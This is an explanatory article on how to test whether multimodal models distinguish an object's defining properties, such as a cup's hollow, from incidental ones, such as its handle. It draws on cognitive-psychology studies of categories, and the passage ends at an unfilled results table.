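# Testing whether multimodal models separate an object's defining properties from its incidental ones

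## What it means for a property to define an object

Most cups have a handle, but a cup without one is still a cup. A solid lump of china shaped like a cup is an ornament or a paperweight, because it has no hollow. Having a hollow is therefore a *defining property* of cups, which a thing must have to belong to that kind. Having a handle is an *incidental property*, because a thing can lack it and still be a cup, however common handles are. Dictionaries mark the difference with words like "usually". WordNet, a database of English word meanings, describes a cup as a small open container that "usually has a handle". Its entry also gives an example sentence about a cup whose handle was missing and lists the paper cup as a kind of cup.

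A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text together, either to match them or to answer questions about them. It learns from large collections of pictures and words, in which cups with handles far outnumber cups without. The model may wrongly treat the handle as a requirement, or it may fail to learn what a cup does require. Researchers look for both errors by questioning models in words, editing photographs and examining the models' internal workings. What a test measures depends on what the tester means by "essential", a word people use in several senses.

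### Four senses of "essential"

Nobody can ride a bicycle with its front wheel off, but the mechanic repairing it still calls it a bicycle. The wheel is required for the bicycle's function but not for its membership in the kind. A part is *functionally essential* if the object cannot do its job without it, even if the object keeps its name.

A property can also matter because it helps people recognise the object. Someone who sees a drop handlebar sticking out from behind a hedge will guess that a bicycle is there and will usually be right, although many bicycles have flat handlebars. Finally, a property can be merely common. Nearly every bicycle in a town may have a rear reflector, but the reflector does not make the bicycle move, and it does little to identify one because lorries and dustbins have reflectors too.

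Test builders differ in which sense of "defining" they use. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of ordinary objects with one part edited out, chosen because the object cannot serve its purpose without it. Examples include a bicycle without its front wheel and a mug without its handle. The mug is a doubtful example even by this functional rule, since it still holds coffee and is just hot to pick up. The handle is not defining by the membership rule, because a mug without one is still a mug. A model that reports a handle on the broken mug has misread the picture, but this alone does not show that it misunderstands what a mug is.

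The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes a "modal" sense, in which an essential property is one that an object must have, from a "whatness" sense, in which an essential property answers the question of what the object is. A property can be essential in the first sense but not the second. Socrates must be identical to himself, for example, but we don't learn what he is from that. "Defining" is used here in the modal sense, but applied to kinds rather than individuals. Philosophers often ask about an individual (could this very dog have failed to be a dog?), whereas the tests concern kinds (could something lack a handle and be a cup?). The definition includes some trivial properties, such as taking up space, which every cup must do but which are not useful for testing.

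### Necessary, sufficient, common and telling

A property is *necessary* for a kind if every possible member has it. A set of properties is *sufficient* if anything that has the whole set is a member. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, illustrate both with the square, which is a closed figure with four sides, equal sides and equal angles. A figure that lacks any of these properties is not a square, and any figure that has them all is one. Having a hollow is necessary for a cup but not sufficient, since bowls and buckets have hollows too. Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether everyday kinds have a complete list of defining properties, but a single property can be necessary even if nobody can complete the list.

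Necessity concerns what could be the case, so counting actual objects cannot settle whether a property is necessary. Smith and Medin illustrate this with bachelors. If no bachelor wore a wedding band, going without one would be as common among bachelors as being unmarried, but only being unmarried would be a condition of being a bachelor.

Two frequencies matter for testing. *Prevalence* is the share of a kind's members that have a property, P(property | kind). *Cue validity* is the probability that something with the property belongs to the kind, P(kind | property). *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) illustrates cue validity with the probability that an object is a bird given that it has wings, and calls prevalence "category validity".

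Some invented counts show how the measures separate. Imagine an inventory of 1,000 household objects, of which 200 are cups.

| Property | Cups with it (of 200) | Other objects with it (of 800) | Prevalence among cups | Cue validity for "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a hollow that can hold a drink | 200 | 300 | 100% | 200/500 = 40% |
| Has a handle | 180 | 270 | 90% | 180/450 = 40% |
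| Stands on a saucer | 60 | 15 | 30% | 60/75 = 80% |
| Is kept indoors | 200 | 800 | 100% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

Only the hollow is defining, yet it has the same cue validity as the handle and half that of standing on a saucer, which is plainly incidental. It also has the same prevalence as being kept indoors, which is incidental too, since a cup carried into the garden is still a cup. (Corter and Gluck have a similar case in black ink, which does not distinguish tabloids because all other newspapers use it too.) A necessary property must have a prevalence of 100%, so the 20 cups without handles show that a handle is not necessary. But a prevalence of 100% does not show that a property is necessary, because the inventory may simply lack a counter-example. Likewise, a sufficient property must have a cue validity of 100%, but reaching 100% in some collection does not make a property sufficient.

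People distinguish fairly well between properties that define an object and properties that are only common in it or useful for identifying it. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, collected ratings from 84 English speakers on 208 general statements about objects, people and animals. They measured prevalence with questions such as how likely airplanes are to have seatbelts, and cue validity with questions such as how likely unknown things with wings are to be airplanes. They also asked how true each statement was, from −3 to +3, and then how true it was with a reason attached. "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "Airplanes have wings *because they are airplanes*" scored 2.6. "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same reason added. The difference between the two kinds of statement remained after Hu and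 colleagues controlled for prevalence and cue validity.

The rating identifies properties that belong to the normal form of a kind, and individual members can lack some of them. A property that something has "because it is an airplane" is therefore not always one that every airplane must have. For example, a dog has four legs because it is a dog, but a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog.

### How the models handle a picture

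The older of the two designs in use matches images to text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers (a vector). Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training brings the vectors of an image and its own caption closer in direction and moves those of mismatched images and captions apart. To name an object, the user writes one caption for each candidate, such as "A photo of a cup" and "A photo of a bowl", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's.

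The result always depends on which captions the model is given. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scaling factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and converts the products into probabilities that add up to 1. In an invented example, a picture of a cup without a handle has a similarity of 0.27 to the cup caption and 0.25 to the bowl caption. At a factor of 100, the probability of "cup" is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. Adding a "tumbler" caption with a similarity of 0.28 lowers the probability of "cup" to about 26%, even though the picture and its similarity to the cup caption are unchanged.

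Newer models, often called multimodal language models, write their answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets the language model draw on the encoder's output. Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download, has all three parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), its vision encoder turns the image into a grid of features. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", a vector in the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model receives the visual tokens along with the user's question and generates an answer piece by piece. The Qwen Team first trained only the merger, on material that included image-caption pairs, and then trained all three components together on a mixture that included plain text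 and questions about images.

An answer from such a model therefore has two possible sources. If the model is asked whether the cup in a photograph has a handle, "yes" may come from the visual tokens or from what the language model has learned about cups in general. On an ordinary photograph of an ordinary cup, both sources lead to the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer which one produced it.

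### Why ordinary pictures settle so little

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 photographs of cups, 990 of them with handles. It could learn that a cup is a small open vessel for drinking, or that a cup is a small open vessel for drinking that has a handle. Both rules give the same result on the 990 photographs, so only the other ten can favour one rule over the other, and some of those may be captioned "tumbler" or "espresso" instead of "cup". The problem is worse for the hollow, because all 1,000 cups have one and solid cup-shaped objects rarely appear in photographs. There may be no picture that separates "has a hollow" from "has roughly this outline".

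*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning (2020)* describes this situation more generally as underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on data like the training data. Those predictors can still behave differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favours the one its designers would want. *Trustworthy Machine Learning (2023)* gives the extreme case, in which colour, shape and scale would each be enough for a perfect score on the training set, so the training set does not determine which of them the model should use.

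In simplified, controlled experiments, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization? (2025)* found that models got better at handling new combinations of objects and attributes when they were trained on more varied combinations, but not when they were just given more of the same kind of data. This suggests that a few hundred pictures of cups without handles would help a model more than another million pictures of cups with handles.

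Captions could supply what the pictures lack, but people rarely write down what everyone can see or take for granted. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics (2026)* reports that people systematically leave certain types of information out of image captions, and that VLMs trained on those captions do poorly at the types of reasoning that depend on it. Applying this finding to hollows and handles is an inference, because the paper studies reasoning skills rather than the parts of objects, but it is a natural one, since few people would mention in a caption that a cup is hollow. The Qwen Team had a model rewrite web captions to include more detail about objects' attributes, which may fill some of the gap, but a more detailed description of a cup with a handle still doesn't show whether a cup needs one.

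Plain text is a better source for this distinction because phrases like WordNet's "usually has a handle" state it outright. The language model inside a multimodal model was trained on a great deal of text, so the multimodal model could draw the distinction correctly in words but fail to apply it to a photograph.

### Two errors and three kinds of question

A model makes a *false requirement* when it treats an incidental property as defining, for example by refusing to count a cup as a cup because the handle is missing. It makes a *missed requirement* when it treats a defining property as optional, for example by accepting the solid china lump as a cup because the outline and handle are right. A model can avoid every false requirement by calling everything a cup, or every missed requirement by calling nothing a cup, so a test for only one of the errors can be passed without distinguishing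 defining properties from incidental ones.

Testers can ask three kinds of question. One is a *presence question*, which asks whether a named part or object is visible in an image. Luo and colleagues ask "Is there a/an [part] visible in the image" and offer three answers: clearly visible, visible but hard to see, and not visible. They ask this about an *edited pair*, an original photograph and a copy changed in one respect, with each image in a separate request. Suppose the original shows a cup with a handle and the copy shows the same cup without it. If the model finds the handle in the original, it can connect the word "handle" to that part at that angle and resolution, and the wording of the question is not pushing it towards "not visible". Problems with recognition or wording are then less likely to explain a wrong answer about the copy. The error suggests that the model's expectation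 about cups has overridden the picture, but the model may expect a handle only because most cups have one, not because it treats a handle as necessary to being a cup.

A *naming question* asks what the object in an image is. It comes closer to testing membership because it shows whether removing a property changes the name. But either answer can mislead. A model may answer "bowl" for a cup without a handle because it has lost a useful cue, as a person might at a distance, even if it doesn't treat the handle as a condition of being a cup. It may also answer "cup" because it didn't detect that the handle was missing, so the answer is no evidence that it treats the handle as incidental. Asking the presence question about the same image helps with this second problem.

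The most direct test is the *necessity question*, which asks whether something could lack a property and still be an object of that kind. For example, could a thing without a handle be a cup? The question's weakness is that it needs no image, so a model can answer correctly from text about cups and still rely on the handle when it names a photograph. If a model answers that a cup can lack a handle, reports that no handle is visible in a picture of a cup, and then calls the object a bowl, it has not applied its correct answer when naming it. One picture cannot show whether the model treated the handle as a requirement or only as a strong cue.

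## Deciding which properties are defining before testing a model

Before testing a model, the tester needs an answer key that lists properties for each kind of object and labels each one defining or incidental. A mistake in the key leads to a false finding about the model. If the key wrongly labels a cup's handle as defining, a model that correctly answers that a cup can lack a handle will be marked wrong.

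### Why a dictionary or a list of parts is not enough

WordNet's entry for cups says "usually has a handle", so a handle is not a defining property of a cup, but dictionary definitions are rarely this clear. WordNet's entry for the drinking mug mentions the handle without "usually". That could mean that a mug must have a handle, or only that the handle is a quick way to tell a mug from similar objects.

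A list of a cup's parts would include the handle, the rim and the base, but it wouldn't show which of them a cup could lack and still be a cup. It would also omit the hollow, which isn't a part. Some testers, including Luo and colleagues, sort parts by whether the object works without them. This identifies functionally essential parts, which need not be defining, as the bicycle in the repair shop shows.

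Psychologists often ask people to list an object's properties and then count how many people mention each one. But people leave out obvious properties, as they do in captions. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, compared kinds at different levels of detail, such as furniture, table and card table. At the most specific level, people listed fewer parts, although they judged more parts to be true of the object. Perhaps they don't write that a card table has a top because it seems too obvious. A count of mentions may likewise rank a cup's handle highly and omit its hollow.

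The tester therefore has to ask people about each property directly. How people answer depends a good deal on the wording.

### Properties a thing has because of its kind

"Because it is a dog" is an acceptable, if not very informative, answer to why an animal has four legs. "Because it is a barn" is a much worse answer to why a building is red, even where nearly all barns are red. Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, explain the contrast by distinguishing two ways people connect a property to a kind. People see a *principled connection* between dogs and having four legs, which makes having four legs a k-property of dogs. They see only a *statistical connection* between dogs and being brown, which makes being brown a t-property. *Do Ducks Lay Eggs* describes both as frequent properties, but only k-properties as ones people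 expect an individual to have because of its kind.

Prasada and Dillingham ran six experiments in which participants judged sentences about k-properties and t-properties. Some sentences explained a property by naming the kind, as in the dog and barn examples, and others were about what members of the kind ought to be like. Participants accepted both sorts of sentence more readily for k-properties than for t-properties. The "because they are airplanes" ratings that Hu and colleagues collected come from this line of work. Four-year-olds make the distinction about as sharply as adults.

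In 2013 Prasada, Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues extended the work to sentences that people accept even though most members of the kind lack the property. Most ducks do not lay eggs, since males and ducklings don't, but participants treated "ducks lay eggs" like a sentence about a k-property. They did not treat "sharks attack swimmers" that way, because people accept that sentence on the basis of a different connection between kind and property: they think something about sharks causes the attacks.

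A tester can't establish that handles are a defining property of cups just by asking people "Do cups have handles?" According to *Do Ducks Lay Eggs*, people judge a general statement of this form true if the property is characteristic of the kind, if it is striking and some members have it, or if most members have it, so a "yes" doesn't show which reason they had. Statements about purpose are more selective. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, point out that "cars are for driving" sounds true and "cars are for parking" sounds false, although people park cars as often as they drive them.

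Asking whether a cup has a property "because it is a cup" screens out properties such as standing on a saucer. But a dog's four legs would pass the same test without being defining. Prasada and Dillingham (2009), in *Representation of Principled Connections*, distinguish principled connections like this one from logical, statistical and causal ones. For each property that passes the "because" question, the tester still has to ask whether a cup could lack it and still be a cup.

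### The raccoon, the coffeepot and the insect that was once a bird

In work published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil used stories to ask children questions of this kind. JoVE's laboratory-methods video *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes the study. In one story, a raccoon is changed in stages until it resembles a skunk in every way, with a white stripe down its black back and implanted glands that make it smell like one. Keil then asked the children whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. He told similar stories about artifacts, including one about a tire made into a shoe.

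In JoVE's version of the procedure, the experimenter tells each child 16 stories, half of them about artifacts, with pictures of the object before and after the change. In the best-known artifact story, doctors saw off a coffeepot's handle, spout and base, attach a perch, cut a window in the side and fill the pot with bird food. If a child invents a compromise such as "coffee-feeder", the experimenter asks them to choose between the old name and the new one. The experimenter also asks for reasons, and two people independently code the answers on a scale of 1 to 3.

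Younger children tended to say that the raccoon had become a skunk, while older children tended to say that it was still a raccoon. Both younger and older children thought the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. JoVE's explanation is that people believe living things have some internal feature that surgery does not change.

Lance Rips tried something similar with adults, also in 1989. In one of his stories, toxic waste turns a bird-like creature into one that looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind, and the offspring are bird-like. Readers rated the changed animals as more typical of the new kind, but leaned towards saying they still belonged to the original kind. On a scale reversed here so that 1 means the original kind and 10 the new one, the average was about 7.1 for which kind the animal was more typical of and about 4.5 for which kind it was more likely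 to be.

This result is less solid than its fame suggests. When other psychologists repeated the experiment with 32 Princeton students, the averages were 8.5 and 4.8, similar to Rips's. But the 4.8 averaged two opposed groups, twelve students who consistently said the accident had changed what the animal was and twenty who thought it had not. In a second experiment, each student answered questions about only typicality or only membership, and the gap between the two disappeared. Apparently, students in the first experiment had separated the two partly because they saw both questions together.

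In a third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia classified each animal before and after its change. After the change, they chose the new kind 84% of the time if the story mentioned that the offspring resembled the original animal, and 95% of the time if it did not. Depending on which of these experiments a tester relied on, "has skunk parents" could be labelled either defining or incidental. It would be sensible to try several wordings on separate groups of people before using any.

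The difference between animals and artifacts is better supported, at least as a difference in emphasis. When people judge whether an X would still be an X after one change, chromosomes or molecules matter more for natural kinds, and function matters more for artifacts. Hampton, Storms and colleagues found in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* that an artifact's current function outweighed both its original purpose and its appearance. For plants and animals, people considered appearance and behaviour, inner biological function, and what the offspring were like. A tester therefore can't assume that a rule for artifacts also works for animals.

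### Do everyday kinds have definitions?

One objection to writing any key is that everyday kinds may have no defining properties to list. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Chess, patience, football and a child throwing a ball against a wall are all games, but it is hard to find anything interesting that they all have in common. Patience has no opponent, and the child isn't trying to win. Wittgenstein compared the overlapping similarities among games to those within a family, where some members share a nose and others a way of walking.

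Rosch and Mervis found a way to measure this family resemblance. They had people list the attributes of a kind's members and rate how typical each member was. People rated a member as more typical when more of the other members shared its attributes, and less typical when it shared attributes with a contrasting kind. In artificial categories, where the experimenters controlled the attributes, items with stronger family resemblance were also easier to learn and quicker to identify afterwards. It's not obvious why any of this would happen if people sorted things by checking a definition, since every item that met the definition would be an equally good member.

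One reply is that typicality varies even for categories with a clear definition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though oddness is not a matter of degree. Perhaps people use common properties to identify things quickly and keep a defining "core" for difficult cases. For artifacts, the usual candidate for this core is function, so a chair would be anything that is for sitting on in a certain way.

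Malt and Johnson, in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function is a defining property, using descriptions of 12 artifacts. In the first experiment they kept the function and changed the physical features. One object had a sweater's function, giving extra warmth to the arms and upper body when worn over a shirt, but it was rubber, buckled across the back and had sleeves ending in gloves. Forty people rated whether each object was the artifact in question, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is"). The altered objects had a mean rating of 4.35, compared with 6.58 for normal versions. Five of the 12 altered objects fell below the midpoint, so having the right function was not sufficient.

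Malt and Johnson's second experiment, with 56 people, kept the objects' features and changed their function. The most extreme descriptions explicitly ruled out the normal function. The boat, for example, was described as a wedge-shaped thing with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides that collected samples of sea life by machine and never allowed anyone on board. Seven of the 12 objects in this condition still scored above the midpoint. Malt and Johnson concluded that the usual function is not strictly necessary either.

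Someone could object that Malt and Johnson described the functions too narrowly, since a boat that carries samples is still carrying something over water. They answer that if a boat's function is to hold anything above water, rafts and life preservers share it, so it no longer distinguishes boats from other things. This is a good argument against using function as a complete definition, but it shows only that the broad function is not sufficient. The function might well be necessary, and an answer key needs only properties that are individually necessary.

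The averages also don't show that people agreed. The mean for the most extreme descriptions was 4.14, barely above the point on the scale marked "can't decide", and that mean could come from general uncertainty or from people who were sure of opposite answers. The case against definitions is strong enough that a tester should expect some kinds, such as "game", to have no defining properties worth testing, but it doesn't show that a thing with no hollow could be a cup.

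### Matching bananas with boomerangs

If properties don't divide cleanly into defining and incidental, a tester can measure how central each one is. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben did this in an experiment that also separates centrality from frequency. Bananas and boomerangs are both typically curved, but the curve seems to matter more to a boomerang. To check such intuitions, they paired each adjective with two nouns and asked 24 people how many out of 100 examples of each noun would fit the adjective. They kept only the noun pairs for which at least 20 of the 24 answered 0 or 1 for both nouns. Another 14 people rated, from 0 to 10, the extent to which a thing fitting each description would still belong to its kind.

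| Change | Kind expected to tolerate it better | Mean rating | Kind expected to tolerate it worse | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | Banana | 3.79 | Boomerang | 1.14 |
| Square | Cantaloupe | 2.36 | Basketball | 0.21 |
| Wooden | Doormat | 4.93 | Skillet | 1.93 |
| Polka-dot | Fire hydrant | 7.43 | Yield sign | 3.71 |
| Two-wheeled | Car | 2.43 | Truck | 2.43 |

In 14 of the 15 pairs that met the frequency condition, more people favoured the object that Medin and Shoben had expected to tolerate the change. People thought straight bananas were about as rare as straight boomerangs, so rarity cannot explain why they accepted the straight banana more readily.

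The ratings can't be used directly as labels, though. A straight banana got only 3.79 out of 10 and a square cantaloupe 2.36, although Medin and Shoben thought a peculiarly shaped cantaloupe was still a cantaloupe. Participants may have been partly rating how good an example each object was. The experiment supports comparing the ratings within a pair.

In 1998, Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn proposed another measure of centrality, in which a property is central to the extent that other properties depend on it. The centrality of property *i* is c_i = Σ_j d_ij c_j, where d_ij is how strongly property *j* depends on property *i*. Every c starts at 1, and the calculation is repeated. Suppose people rate dependence from 0 to 3, and say that a cup's ability to hold a drink depends on the hollow at 3 and on the handle at 0, while its comfort in the hand when full of tea depends on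 the hollow at 1 and on the handle at 2. After one round, the hollow has a centrality of 4 and the handle 2. This measure is useful for ranking properties, but it would also give very high scores to functionally essential parts, such as a bicycle's front wheel, whether or not they are defining.

The most valuable part of Medin and Shoben's design for testing models is that it matches how common a property is across two kinds. Suppose straight bananas and straight boomerangs are equally rare in a model's training data. If the model treats both as equally doubtful members of their kinds, its answers may come from frequency alone. If it accepts the straight banana more readily, as people do, something other than that frequency is affecting its answers. A tester can also match two properties of a single kind. In the invented household inventory, having a hollow and being kept indoors were equally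 common among cups, so a model that treats only the hollow as necessary is not relying on how common each property is.

But the hollow had the higher cue validity. A model that rejected solid cups and accepted garden cups could have been relying on cue validity instead, so a good matched pair needs to be close on both measures. Medin and Shoben didn't measure cue validity. They argued that it was unlikely to explain pairs such as yellow cherries and yellow blood, which is plausible, but it could still explain other pairs.

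Frequency estimates also need care. Medin and Shoben mention that, according to experts, only one of the three types of boomerang is curved. Their participants evidently had the curved type in mind, so the guess of 0 or 1 in 100 described the boomerangs they had come across, not boomerangs in general. A model's training data contain a different set of examples. Where those data are open to inspection, it's better to count how often a property occurs in them than to rely on people's estimates.

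### A label sheet for "cup" and "mug"

A label sheet could begin with the method Malt and Johnson used to prepare their study. They asked one group of people to name kinds similar to each object, and another to describe the object's function in enough detail to distinguish it from those kinds. A third group read the descriptions and wrote down what came to mind, which showed whether the descriptions fitted. For a cup, the similar kinds would probably include mugs, glasses and bowls. Comparing a cup with each of them brings up properties that people might otherwise leave out.

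Next, the tester asks judges about each property. It helps to ask separately about an object made without the property and one that lost it later. The invented figures below show how many of 20 judges might say that the object is still a cup, or still a mug.

| Kind | Property | Made without it | Lost it later | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup | Hollow that can hold a drink | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Defining, for undamaged objects |
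| Cup | Handle | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Incidental |
| Cup | Stands on a saucer | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Incidental |
| Mug | Hollow that can hold a drink | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Defining, for undamaged objects |
| Mug | Handle | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Incidental if it broke off, disputed if it was never there |

Nearly everyone agrees that a mug whose handle has snapped off is still a mug, so a mug doesn't strictly need a handle. The disagreement is about whether it must have been made with one. Eleven judges would call a straight-sided china vessel that never had a handle a tumbler or a cup. The six votes for the hollow come from people who think a flattened paper cup is still a cup. By the same strict standard, a cup must have been made with a hollow but need not still have one. The tester can avoid that argument by using only objects that were solid from the start, such as the lump of china.

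This matters when the test uses pictures. If an editor removes the handle from a photograph of a mug and leaves a smooth wall, the object looks like a vessel that never had a handle. Half the judges would not call it a mug, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for answering "tumbler". The right answer would be much clearer if the edit left two broken stumps. The question of whether a handle is present has the same answer for both edits, because neither picture shows one.

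When judges disagree, the tester should first find out whether they understood the question the same way. Asking for reasons, as in the raccoon procedure, may show that some judges pictured a broken mug and others a tumbler, in which case the tester should rewrite the question. If the split remains, the tester can also look at each judge's answers, not only the totals. Nine judges who also accept jugs and teapots made without handles probably have a consistent rule about handles, as the two groups of Princeton students did about animals. Answers with no pattern are more likely to be guesses.

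Some properties will remain in dispute. Testers should leave these out of any right-or-wrong score, but can still use them to see whether the model's answers are also divided. They should set the cut-off before the answers come in. For example, a property could count as defining if no more than 5% of judges say that an object could lack it, and as incidental if at least 95% say so.

Twenty judges are too few for a cut-off that strict. If 14% of all speakers would accept a cup without a hollow, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen speakers accepts it is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So a unanimous panel of 20 doesn't rule out a sizeable minority of speakers who disagree. With a unanimous panel of 60, the minority that would be missed with the same 5% chance shrinks from 14% of speakers to about 5%.

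The tester also has to decide whose usage counts. An expert on boomerangs and a person who has only seen them in cartoons will give different answers about whether a boomerang must be curved, and both may be right about the word as they use it. For household objects, ordinary speakers seem the better judges, provided they speak the language used in the test. For species or chemicals, the tester has more reason to ask a specialist. Whichever group supplies the answers, the tester should word the questions to make clear which usage applies.

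### What a photograph cannot show

The label sheet may contain properties that cannot be tested with images. Malt and Johnson report that many psychologists follow the philosopher Hilary Putnam in taking the core of a natural kind to be an underlying trait, such as a species' genetic code or a substance's chemical composition. On Putnam's view, a liquid that looked and tasted just like water but was made of something else would not be water, even though it would look the same in a photograph.

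The raccoon example has the same problem. A model that answers "skunk" when given a picture of the animal after surgery has made the best guess the picture allows, and a zoologist would make the same one. The answer doesn't show whether the model treats looking like a skunk as enough to be one. The tester could mention the surgery in the question, but then the deciding information would be in the text, and the picture would add little to what a text-only question would show.

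Artifacts are easier, although their defining properties can also be invisible. Malt and Johnson cite an earlier finding by Rips that people tend to classify an umbrella-like object as a lampshade if they learn that its maker intended it as one, and a photograph can't show that intention. The best properties for an image test are therefore ones that judges agree on and that a camera can record, which in practice mostly means the shapes and parts of artifacts. The picture also has to be taken from an angle that shows the property. A solid china cup and a hollow one look the same from the side at table height, so a test of the hollow needs a picture taken from above.

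## Asking models in words which properties are essential

A language model can answer the same questions as the judges who fill in a label sheet. For a cup's handle, there are four to ask:

1. How true is it that cups have handles?
2. How true is it that cups have handles *because they are cups*?
3. How likely is a cup to have a handle?
4. Could a thing without a handle be a cup?

Hu and colleagues asked people versions of the first three questions and also tested whether language models draw the same distinctions. Only the fourth, the necessity question, is about category membership. The two main studies of language models in this area omit it, which limits what they can show about defining properties.

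People's answers to the first question depend partly on prevalence and cue validity. In 2022 Soo Hyun Ryu, Wonsuk Yang and Jong Park fitted a formula to people's ratings, which Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduced from the same data:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable a statement is, from −3 to +3, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. Suppose people think 30% of cups stand on saucers and rate standing on a saucer as a fairly good sign of a cup (+2). The formula gives about 1.1, so they would tend to accept "cups stand on saucers" even though most cups don't. If handles had a prevalence of 90 and a cue validity of 0, "cups have handles" would score about 1.8, so people would tend to accept it too, though neither property is defining.

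### Wording the necessity question

Small changes to the fourth question change what it asks.

| Wording | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Do all cups have handles? | It asks about the cups that exist, so a property that all cups merely happen to have would pass. |
| Must a cup have a handle? | "Must" can mean "ought to", and a cup for hot tea perhaps ought to have one. |
| Is a cup without a hollow still a cup? | It calls the object a cup before asking whether it is one. |
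| If a cup's handle broke off, would it still be a cup? | It covers only objects that lose the property later. |
| A potter makes a small vessel for drinking tea, with no handle. Is it a cup? | It covers only objects made without the property, and the answer depends on the rest of the description. |

The last two are the most useful, provided the tester asks both, as on the label sheet.

The word "all" causes more problems than the table suggests. Abassy and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to accept "all ducks lay eggs", even though male ducks don't, and that language models overgeneralise in a similar way. Models that take images can make the opposite error and reject "all" statements that are true. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) asked ten VLMs about sets of objects, such as cubes that were all blue. Many of the models did no better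 than chance when the right answer to "are all of them blue?" was yes, but did well when none of the objects had the colour asked about. They seemed to lean towards "no" whenever a question contained "all".

A model with that lean would correctly say that not all cups have handles, but it would also wrongly say that not all cups have hollows. The tester would then record that the model missed a requirement, when the wording caused the error. Asking "Could a thing without a hollow be a cup?" reverses the correct answers, so "no" is right for the hollow and wrong for the handle. The tester should ask about every property in both forms, in separate conversations, and count an answer only if both replies imply the same thing about the property.

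### Holding prevalence constant

Defining properties are on average more common than incidental ones, so a model can appear to separate them by tracking frequency alone. Suppose a model answers the "because they are cups" question purely by prevalence, giving 3 to a property that every cup has, 0 to one that half of them have, and other scores in proportion. With the invented household inventory, it would give 3 to the hollow, 3 to being kept indoors, 2.4 to the handle and −1.2 to standing on a saucer. The hollow, which is the defining property, would score well above the incidental average of 1.4, but the model would not distinguish it from being kept indoors, which is equally common.

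When there are many statements, testers make this comparison by regression. They use the model's rating and the property's prevalence together to predict whether each property is principled (a thing has it because of the kind of thing it is) or merely statistical. The regression measures how much the rating adds to what prevalence already predicts.

Hu and colleagues used this method on eight language models, all now old, in results first presented at a 2024 conference. Six of the models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2) were not built to answer questions, so the researchers measured how closely a model's vector for a word such as "airplanes" matched its vector for a property such as "have wings". Principled properties matched more closely than statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared once prevalence was held constant, as it would for the imaginary model.

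Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly to rate all 208 statements from −3 to +3, and averaged 15 answers per statement from each model. Each statement included the reason ("Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings"). With prevalence held constant, GPT-3.5's ratings barely predicted the type of property (t = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance), while GPT-4's predicted it strongly (t = 5.18). Across individual statements, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.21 and 0.28 for the BERT-type models.

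The improvement from the six older models to GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because the method also changed. The older models were measured by the closeness of two vectors, while GPT-3.5 answered "because" questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got the same prompts, so comparing them is fairer, but a weak result for one and a strong result for the other don't directly test the difference between them.

GPT-4 learned to make the principled–statistical distinction from its training data, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which data were responsible. The study's result answers some psychologists' argument that nobody could learn the distinction from associations, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammar.

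### Ducks that lay eggs and cars that have radios

The best current evidence comes from Abassy and colleagues' study, published in October 2026. They tested twelve models, including two released in 2026 that reason before they answer. The test sentences included 84 that Prasada, Khemlani and colleagues had used with people in 2013, twelve of each of seven types. Another 732 came from Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues' (2024) collection of sentences that people had written online.

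Abassy and colleagues asked models to rate how *characteristic* each property was of its kind, from −3 to +3, instead of asking a "because" question. They explained in the prompt that a kind is disposed to have its characteristic properties, "whether or not every member does". All twelve models rated the three types of sentence that express a principled connection (such as "ants are insects", "tigers are striped" and "ducks lay eggs") higher than the other four types. For nine models, the ranking of the seven types clearly followed people's ranking.

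A model could pass most of these comparisons by tracking prevalence. The exception compares sentences like "ducks lay eggs" with sentences like "cars have radios". People judge properties like laying eggs to be slightly less common, at 69% on average against 74%, so a model that relied on prevalence would rate them as less characteristic. The table shows how much more characteristic each model rated them, after Abassy and colleagues controlled for that model's own prevalence estimates.

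| Model | Difference in rating | Statistically clear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
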